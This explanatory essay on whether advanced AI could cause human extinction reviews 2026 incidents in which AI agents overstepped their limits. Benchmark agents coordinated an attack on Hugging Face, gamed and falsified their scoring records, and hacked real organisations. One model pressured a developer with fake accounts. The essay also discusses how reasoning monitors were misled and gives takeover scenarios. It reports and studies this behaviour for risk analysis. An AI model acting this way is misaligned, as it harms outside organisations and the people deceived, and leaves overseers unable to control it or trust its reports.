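The evidence that AI could surpass people is strong in some fields and weak in others. Models have already broken into real companies while working unattended for hours or days. That doesn't make them better than the best human hackers, but they may not need to be. In July, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of putting 700 people to work on one target at a few days' notice, which a criminal gang could hardly do.

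The strongest example in science is OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Biologists have to test a new drug on living things, which takes time and a laboratory no matter how clever the drug's designer is. AI may therefore become superhuman at mathematics well before it becomes superhuman at biology, which the most frightening scenarios depend on.

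The evidence on persuasion is the thinnest. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. In the test, Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code by using fake accounts, the sort of tactic human fraudsters use every day.

Hamiel points out that people can easily manipulate AI systems too, and he ridicules the idea that an AI system could talk all of humanity into suicide. It surely couldn't, but it would only have to persuade a few people with access to something dangerous, and they couldn't try to manipulate it in return until they realized what was happening.

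### The Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face is the most important evidence that models can pursue goals their developers never intended. OpenAI was running a benchmark in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had accidentally received tasks with no solution, and some of those agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

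Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

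The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark was scored. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records, and they attacked Hugging Face in search of clues. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was not part of their assignment.

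They were also surprisingly well organized. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents then passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", which may overstate their sacrifice. Some of the agents that took these risks had little to lose, because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them.

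Agents had deliberately falsified parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. These falsifications were small trials. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and his colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behavior, not whether the company's safeguards had worked. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

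Hundreds of the agents were clearly misaligned, because they chose a target nobody had given them and knowingly went beyond their task. Their willingness to hack something is unsurprising, since they had been told to hack. There was no sign that they sought power for its own sake. The extinction argument requires systems whose unintended goals last longer and reach further than passing a test. Predicting whether training will produce such systems requires extrapolation.

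### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar, though less severe, problems. On 30 July, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. It found a fourth in August. In each incident, a company that builds tests for Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise and said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

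| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security vendor's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a fair target |
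| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to outsiders | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realized it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic at first treated the three incidents it knew about as close to operational failures, because Claude had said it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Evidence that merely made this clearer hardly changed what it did, though it became more willing to admit that someone might get hurt.

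The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

The assessment is reassuring in other respects. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue any goal beyond the task. The company was judging its own models, but it published the worst record in full and agreed to let METR investigate independently.

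A configuration mistake cannot explain everything either, because in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the testers deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is too many runs to dismiss as a freak event. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models were off, as they were in its own tests, so ordinary users would be much less likely to see such behavior.

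### Would anyone notice in time?

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. The company's first search through past runs also missed some that had internet access, so an incident from January came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four incidents.

OpenAI had warning signs before the July attack. Greenblatt reports that, by the company's own account, its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. The company either did not notice this for weeks or did not stop it.

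When Anthropic tested defenses against its incidents, new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behavior. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model mistakenly had, that the events were a simulation. A model could therefore mislead such a monitor without intending to, if its reasoning contained a mistake that made its actions seem harmless.

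Coxon told Mills that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, which would also make good test results less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

The problem came up again when Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated copy of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. On the real internet, they might have behaved well or reasoned their way into the same mistake as Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better behavior. Both explanations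 predict better test scores, so the scores alone cannot show which is right.

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

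A model that is safe because it can't do much damage becomes less safe as it becomes more capable, and Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Jurkovic and his colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

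The review supports both sides of the argument about Coxon. It fits his statement on CNN that current AI does not threaten civilization, and it equally supports his fear that more capable models could arrive before anyone can be sure they are safe.

### From losing control to extinction

Amodei has made the most specific forecast. He wrote on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, which means by March to September 2027. He imagines a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry about what agents may become able to do.

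Even damage on that scale would leave nearly everyone alive. A botnet matters to the extinction argument mainly because it might make an AI system hard to switch off. People would have to clean millions of machines to be sure it was gone. But most hijacked computers would be poorly suited to running a very large AI model, which needs many specialized chips working closely together. So a swarm that controlled the internet might still depend on a few data centers that people could shut down.

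To cause extinction, the system would also need a way to kill people everywhere. The usual suggestions are an engineered disease, a nuclear war, or the collapse of the infrastructure that supplies food, water and power. The critics' case is strongest here, because no AI system has been seen attempting any of these, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about whether one could succeed.

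### Is there a concrete route?

Hamiel advises anyone who hears that AI will cause extinction to ask how. He says the answer is usually that a very powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls "magic, not technology". He also recommends a rebuttal that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, addressed to Coxon's CNN interviewer, Anderson Cooper. Cantrill complains on The Observation Deck that Coxon mentions "extinction-level bioweapons" and attacks on critical infrastructure without elaborating, and is an expert on neither.

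The best reply is that people often fail to foresee what a capable system will do. OpenAI's engineers meant to keep their agents apart and evidently did not anticipate how the agents would contact each other. If someone had warned in June that the agents would organize an attack on another company, they might have been unable to explain how.

But this reply is more convincing about losing control than about extinction. People already knew that computers could be hacked and that isolated systems sometimes leak, but nobody knows whether there is a practical way to kill every human. If there isn't, an AI system can't discover one.

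Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have looked for a way AI could kill everyone. Hamiel quotes their conclusion that they could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could "definitely create an extinction threat". They could not rule it out either, and Hamiel objects that writers always decline to rule it out, which makes tiny possibilities sound likelier than they are. He has a point, but failing to prove that something could definitely happen does not show that its probability is tiny.

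Cantrill cites Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. There is no past case of AI causing extinction, so the evidence has to concern the separate steps that would lead to it. Researchers can test whether a model can keep itself running on hijacked machines. Biologists can judge, in confidence if necessary, whether a designed disease could reach everyone. Because details about such a disease would be dangerous to publish, the people making the claim have an excuse to be vague in public, but they should still consult the experts.

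### Physical limits

Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, because somebody has to act in the physical world and deal with what goes wrong there. He writes that robots can't do this today and don't seem likely to within the period that frightens Coxon. People have given AI whatever power it has over physical things. Benthall adds that AI agents need energy and components, which people could sabotage, and that somebody has to pay to run them.

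One answer is that AI can get people to act on its behalf. During the incident in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an email account. With more money and better judgment, a system might hire contractors who never learn who they are working for. Running a secret weapons program this way would still be far harder than opening an email account, because each contractor could make mistakes, become suspicious or talk.

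A system that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. If it cared about surviving, it would have a reason to wait until robots could do their work. This makes extinction by the end of the decade considerably less plausible, and it is the best reason to doubt Coxon's date. The argument is less reassuring about the longer term, because a system could behave perfectly well while it waited for robots.

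### Serious harm is not extinction

Hamiel reproduces a graph from the AI Impacts survey, which asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. He remarks that being disempowered is "quite a bit different than being dead", and he accepts that the chance of disempowerment is above zero. Cantrill says it would be extraordinary to claim even that AI could kill thousands or millions of people, whereas Hubinger claims it could kill everyone.

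Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction, because the difference between the two is large. An epidemic that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would leave some 800 million survivors. Killing them too would mean reaching remote islands, isolated villages and submarine crews while people did everything they could to prevent it.

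People who share Coxon's fear can reply that permanent disempowerment would be nearly as bad, because humanity could never recover and its survival would depend on the systems' goals. Benton forecasts that, if the pace continues and companies do not take safety more seriously, humanity "could be permanently disempowered" by systems built in the next few years. This fear is reasonable, and it avoids the hardest step in the argument. But it changes the claim, and most people who read that AI "could kill us all" will think of death.

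### Is "AI" too vague a hazard?

Benthall approaches the question as a risk analyst would, defining risk as *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For a house near a river, the hazard is a flood, the exposure is the house's value, and the vulnerability is the share of that value a flood would destroy. In the warnings about extinction, the exposure is every human life, but Benthall finds the hazard, "AI", hopelessly imprecise.

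Benthall prefers a phrase from the computer scientist Cal Newport, "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents", meaning agents built on large language models that work for a long time, without supervision, and with tools that can do harm. He still wants to know how long they work and how dangerous their tools are. He also argues that in most of the scenarios the direct cause of death is something other than AI, such as a virus or a nuclear weapon. If a supervirus is possible at all, people may eventually invent one without AI, so AI only makes it happen sooner. On this view, anyone who is seriously worried should be demanding more money for epidemiology and nuclear disarmament.

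That spending would be worthwhile whether or not Coxon is right. But making a danger arrive sooner can matter a great deal, because vaccines and early-warning systems take years to build. AI could also lower the cost so far that thousands of people could attempt what only a few governments can now. And a misaligned system could look for whichever danger people had prepared for least, so defenses against one disease or one kind of weapon would not be enough.

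Newport's description may be more useful than Benthall allows. It closely fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they worked for days with hacking tools and nobody stopped them. It also gives developers two things to measure: how long an agent can run before a person checks on it, and what it can reach in that time.

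## How much do the probability estimates tell us?

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. This shows how worried one well-placed researcher is, but it is a judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against. Other people's figures run from under 0.01% to 99.9%, partly because they describe different events over different periods. Together, the estimates are good evidence that many people who know AI well take the danger seriously, but they are too rough to distinguish a 3% risk from a 30% one.

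### What does 10% mean?

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, a statement of how strongly he expects something. Roughly, he thinks extinction in the next decade is at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can count whether it rained on about ten of them. Hubinger's figure can't be checked that way, because the next decade will happen only once.

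The usual way to test such a belief is to offer a bet, but someone who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they won. Human survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence about who was right, because both Hubinger and a skeptic who put the risk at 0.01% would expect it. It would favor the skeptic by 0.9999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls the 10% estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, for which there is a century of safety data. She also quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting extinction from AI have no special evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

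Human extinction from AI has no base rate, meaning a frequency in similar past cases, but some estimates of its probability can still be better than others. Engineers can estimate how likely a new type of reactor is to fail before anyone has built one, by working out how often each part fails and combining the results. The argument for extinction also has parts, but nobody has anything like a failure rate for the most important one, which is whether a superintelligence would try to kill everyone and succeed.

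### From ten years to one

Shendruk changes Hubinger's estimate a good deal by describing it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hubinger had said "within the next decade".

Suppose the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year. The chance of surviving all ten years is then 0.9, so the chance of surviving any one of them is 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895. That leaves a risk of about 1% a year. Over *t* years, the risk is

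1 − 0.9^(*t*/10).

From Hubinger's post, it was about 3.3 years to the end of 2029 and 4.3 years to the end of 2030. The formula gives 1 − 0.9^0.33, or 3.4%, by the end of 2029 and 1 − 0.9^0.43, or 4.4%, by the end of 2030. If he had meant 10% by the end of 2030, the same yearly risk would come to about 22% over ten years.

A constant risk doesn't fit Hubinger's fear of superintelligence, because he places most of the danger after a particular event that has not happened yet. It is a reasonable assumption for something like an asteroid impact, which is about as likely in one year as in any other.

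### If the danger depends on superintelligence

In that case, the risk of catastrophe by a given date is the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. The table shows the result for two made-up examples, both of which assume that catastrophe would quickly follow the arrival of superintelligence.

| Illustration | Superintelligence by end of 2030 | Superintelligence by September 2036 | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Extinction by end of 2030 | Extinction by September 2036 |
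|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives early, fairly safe | 60% | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Arrives late, more dangerous | 5% | 40% | 25% | 1.25% | 10% |

Two people with these views could both say "10% within the next decade", even though one thinks extinction by Coxon's deadline is six times as likely as the other does. They would also disagree about what to do. The one who expects superintelligence by 2030 would see little time for slow measures such as a treaty, while the one who expects it later, but thinks it will be harder to control, would favor a long research program.

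Splitting the estimate also lets readers check part of it. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, the person who expected it early should lower their estimate of the risk for the remaining years to about 6%, while the other person should lower theirs only to about 9%.

Published forecasts of how fast AI will advance differ almost as much as the made-up ones. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Either event could bring superintelligence closer without meaning that it had arrived.

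### Estimates of different things

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates from two other insiders, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, that are far above Hubinger's. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports an estimate from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Paul Christiano has described the risk in words instead of giving a number. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The second statement sounds more alarmed, but people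 mean such different things by "meaningful" and "high" that it is hard to tell how far his estimate moved.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest large survey of AI researchers with published estimates of this risk, which had 2,778 respondents and ran in October 2023. The paper also reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

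| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years, to September 2029 |
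| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years, to November 2029 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 100 years |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | About 20% | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 |
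| Ege Erdil | 50% | Full automation | By 2040 |

Neither of Erdil's figures is about harm. AI could do every job without hurting anyone, or kill everyone before it could do them all. A takeover also isn't the same as extinction. Williams's figure is so high partly because it assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

The researchers' 5% estimate covers disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but mentions some evidence that it is a small part.

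Lists of such estimates often mix different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that people define "doom" differently. It includes Amodei's 10–25%, which was his estimate of the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to the full quotation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such an event could leave most people alive.

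The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. The typical researcher's 5% risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.5% per decade. Hubinger's estimate is about twenty times that and, on the same basis, about two hundred times the superforecasters'. The real gaps may be smaller, because few people would spread the risk evenly over a century, and both groups answered years before the events of 2026.

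### How firm are the survey answers?

Researchers disagreed a great deal, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that when the question gave no time limit, the middle 90% of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

The wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with firm views should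 not produce this result.

Forecasts of timing were even less stable. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people reacted to the question.

The tournament's organizers found a more extreme effect among college graduates who were not experts. The graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a minuscule chance, because people who think in whole percentages would more naturally have answered 0% or 1%. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the respondents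 meant the numbers they gave.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a larger survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and many more named misuse or misinformation. This result need not contradict the probability estimates, because the team did not ask for probabilities. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

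### Should insiders' guesses count for more?

VandeHei and Allen gave the best reason to listen to Hubinger, which is that insiders see unreleased models. That access should help them forecast what the next models will be able to do, and so estimate when superintelligence might arrive. It helps less with estimating the chance of extinction afterwards, which depends partly on biology and on how governments would respond.

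Academic researchers may also have been too cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, left academics reluctant to speculate. Its author thinks that academics hardly need to speculate now because so much is already possible, and that AI researchers struggle to name a task AI won't soon be able to do.

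On the other hand, people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. An audience survey shows how large such a selection effect might be. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% before it began, compared with 5% among researchers who had answered a similar question. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the gap may well be that worried people are more likely to attend.

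Selection can't explain the researchers' 5%, though. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

Insiders also read the same essays, go to the same parties and hear each other's numbers. Averaging many people's guesses works well when their mistakes are independent, because high and low guesses partly cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share. So ten alarmed colleagues at Anthropic may provide little more evidence than two or three.

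Kauk's study gives an extreme example of estimates that agree without being independent. He put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating what people had written. A chatbot asked whether Hubinger is right may well repeat his number, but that doesn't confirm it.

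Experts' records on long-range forecasts are weak too. In 2023, the surveyed researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. OpenAI's model proved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The experts badly underestimated AI in this case, which weakens the argument people sometimes make that bad forecasting is a reason to relax.

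Insiders can err in the other direction. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an earlier Claude model made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this estimate as evidence of acceleration but warns that it is probably too high. If people have trouble judging how much a tool helps them now, they are unlikely to estimate the probability of extinction in 2036 precisely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that forecasting is especially hard when AI is improving AI, because small differences in assumptions grow into large differences in the forecast.

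Outsiders can reasonably give insiders' views extra weight on how fast AI is advancing, and much less on the final probability. An outsider who had assumed the risk was zero should still reconsider in light of the insiders' estimates.

### How high would the risk have to be?

One way to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile is to compare the lives it would save on average with the deaths it would lead to. Suppose a year's delay in AI would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 10%, the delay lowers it to 9%, which saves 80 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people on average. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same delay saves about 3 million.

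Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. Around 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, getting it a year later would mean 3 million more deaths. With these invented inputs, the delay is clearly worthwhile at Hubinger's estimate, while its benefits and harms are roughly equal at the superforecasters'. So if one counts only people alive now, a probability above zero isn't enough to justify every precaution. Longtermists also count everyone who might be born later, and on that view even a tiny risk can justify almost any precaution. Critics can fairly object that the conclusion then depends entirely on a number nobody can check.

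Others think companies have no right to impose a risk above some level on people who haven't agreed to it, whatever the benefits. Nanda called a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". On this view, the difference between 10% and 2% hardly matters, since both are far above the risk people accept from an airline or a power station.

Shendruk would rather not base decisions on such figures at all. She argues that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, and points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, including fraud using faked videos and a self-driving car that hit a child. These cases deserve attention, but working on them doesn't stop anyone from working on larger dangers.

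AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that lets companies carry on is also guessing about the future, and may never have stated the odds it assumes. The *FAQ* treats the researchers' answers as rough estimates that call for urgent, more careful study, and advises against acting on the exact numbers. This seems the most sensible way to use them. A 5% guess from thousands of researchers is a good reason to pay for better evidence, but it can't show whether a pause should last six months or three years.

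Researchers may have become more willing to accept the drawbacks of delay. In 2023, 35% of those surveyed said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

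Even with a reliable estimate of the danger, we would still need to know how much a particular measure would reduce it. If a pause wouldn't lower the risk, even a 50% risk is no reason for one. A measure with few drawbacks could be justified against a 1% risk if it halved that risk. Williams's is the only estimate in the table that is tied to whether companies slow down. He reportedly put the risk at 70% if they don't, but there is no matching figure for the risk if they do.

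## What would slowing AI development mean?

Proposals for slowing AI range from stopping all work on stronger models to making a company wait two weeks before it deploys a new one. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban, Bernie Sanders wrote a pause into a bill, and Dario Amodei wants slower progress without a halt. Anthropic has slowed itself down a little, but by early December 2026, no government had required any company to do the same.

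### The proposals compared

The oldest of these proposals is the open letter of March 2023. Its signers wanted every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable, but did not name anyone to verify it. If the companies didn't act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause.

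Coxon's "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" is even less specific. It is one phrase in a post, and he did not say who would impose the ban or what would end it. Taken literally, it would stop more work than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because a company can improve a model without training a larger one.

Sanders and Greg Casar supplied many of those details in a bill they unveiled on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such a system. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

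Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That capability is the right thing to worry about, but a rule based on it would be hard to enforce because nobody has a test for it.

A few people at the companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." A Google DeepMind software engineer, Swante Scholz, thought that banning its development would be a positive change. Hubinger and Marks had not gone this far when they backed Coxon.

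In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access to its models, training methods and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

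He became more specific on 30 November, when he outlined a law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

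| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | Who verifies | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | All developers, by choice or by government order | Not stated | After at least six months |
| Coxon's possible ban, September 2026 | Any improvement in capabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but "temporary" |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Work on the most advanced AI; superintelligence | Developers under US law | A new federal department | The pause ends when rules exist; the superintelligence ban is permanent |
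| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing outright; progress slows | Anthropic at first, then companies that agree | Embedded evaluators | No end date |
| Amodei's outline of a law, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build its successor; models that outrun their safeguards | All US frontier companies | Government, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The wait ends after 60–90 days for each model |

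A pause and a slower pace also carry different political risks. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing would let governments go faster when they were comfortable and slower when they weren't. He complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents attack ideas its supporters don't hold and lets supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. The waiting period in Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, is at least a definite answer to what pacing could mean.

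### Where Coxon and Amodei differ

Coxon and Amodei agree on much of the diagnosis. Both think commercial competition makes the danger worse, both cite the Hugging Face incident, and both want American companies to slow down together. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks* described Amodei's essay as similar to Coxon's thread but less alarmist in tone.

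Amodei and Coxon disagree about a ban. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The third reason matters most, because he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Coxon thinks the companies are heading for something they don't know how to control, and he would presumably say they should already have stopped believing they can build it safely.

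Coxon and Amodei also initially disagreed about who should decide. Coxon objected that private companies were making a choice that affects everyone. Amodei's September plan began with a promise from one of those companies, although he asked governments to hold the others to it and said society must have a say. By November he had moved much closer to Coxon's view, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and that the government should be able to block both a model's release and its training.

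Until such a law exists, though, Anthropic decides for itself whether building the next model is safe enough, and Coxon's complaint still applies to that decision.

### Why rivals race

A company might speed up even if it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or speed up. In this made-up example, the first number in each cell is how much A values the result, and the second is how much B does.

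| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A speeds up** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would most like both to slow down, because neither wants a disaster. But A does worst if it slows down alone, since it loses its customers to B and the danger remains. A should therefore do what it expects B to do, because slowing down gets it 4 rather than 3 if B slows down, and speeding up gets it 2 rather than 1 if B speeds up. B is in the same position, so they can end up racing even though both would prefer not to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both keep their word.

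The choice depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that B slows down, A can expect

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

from slowing down, and

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

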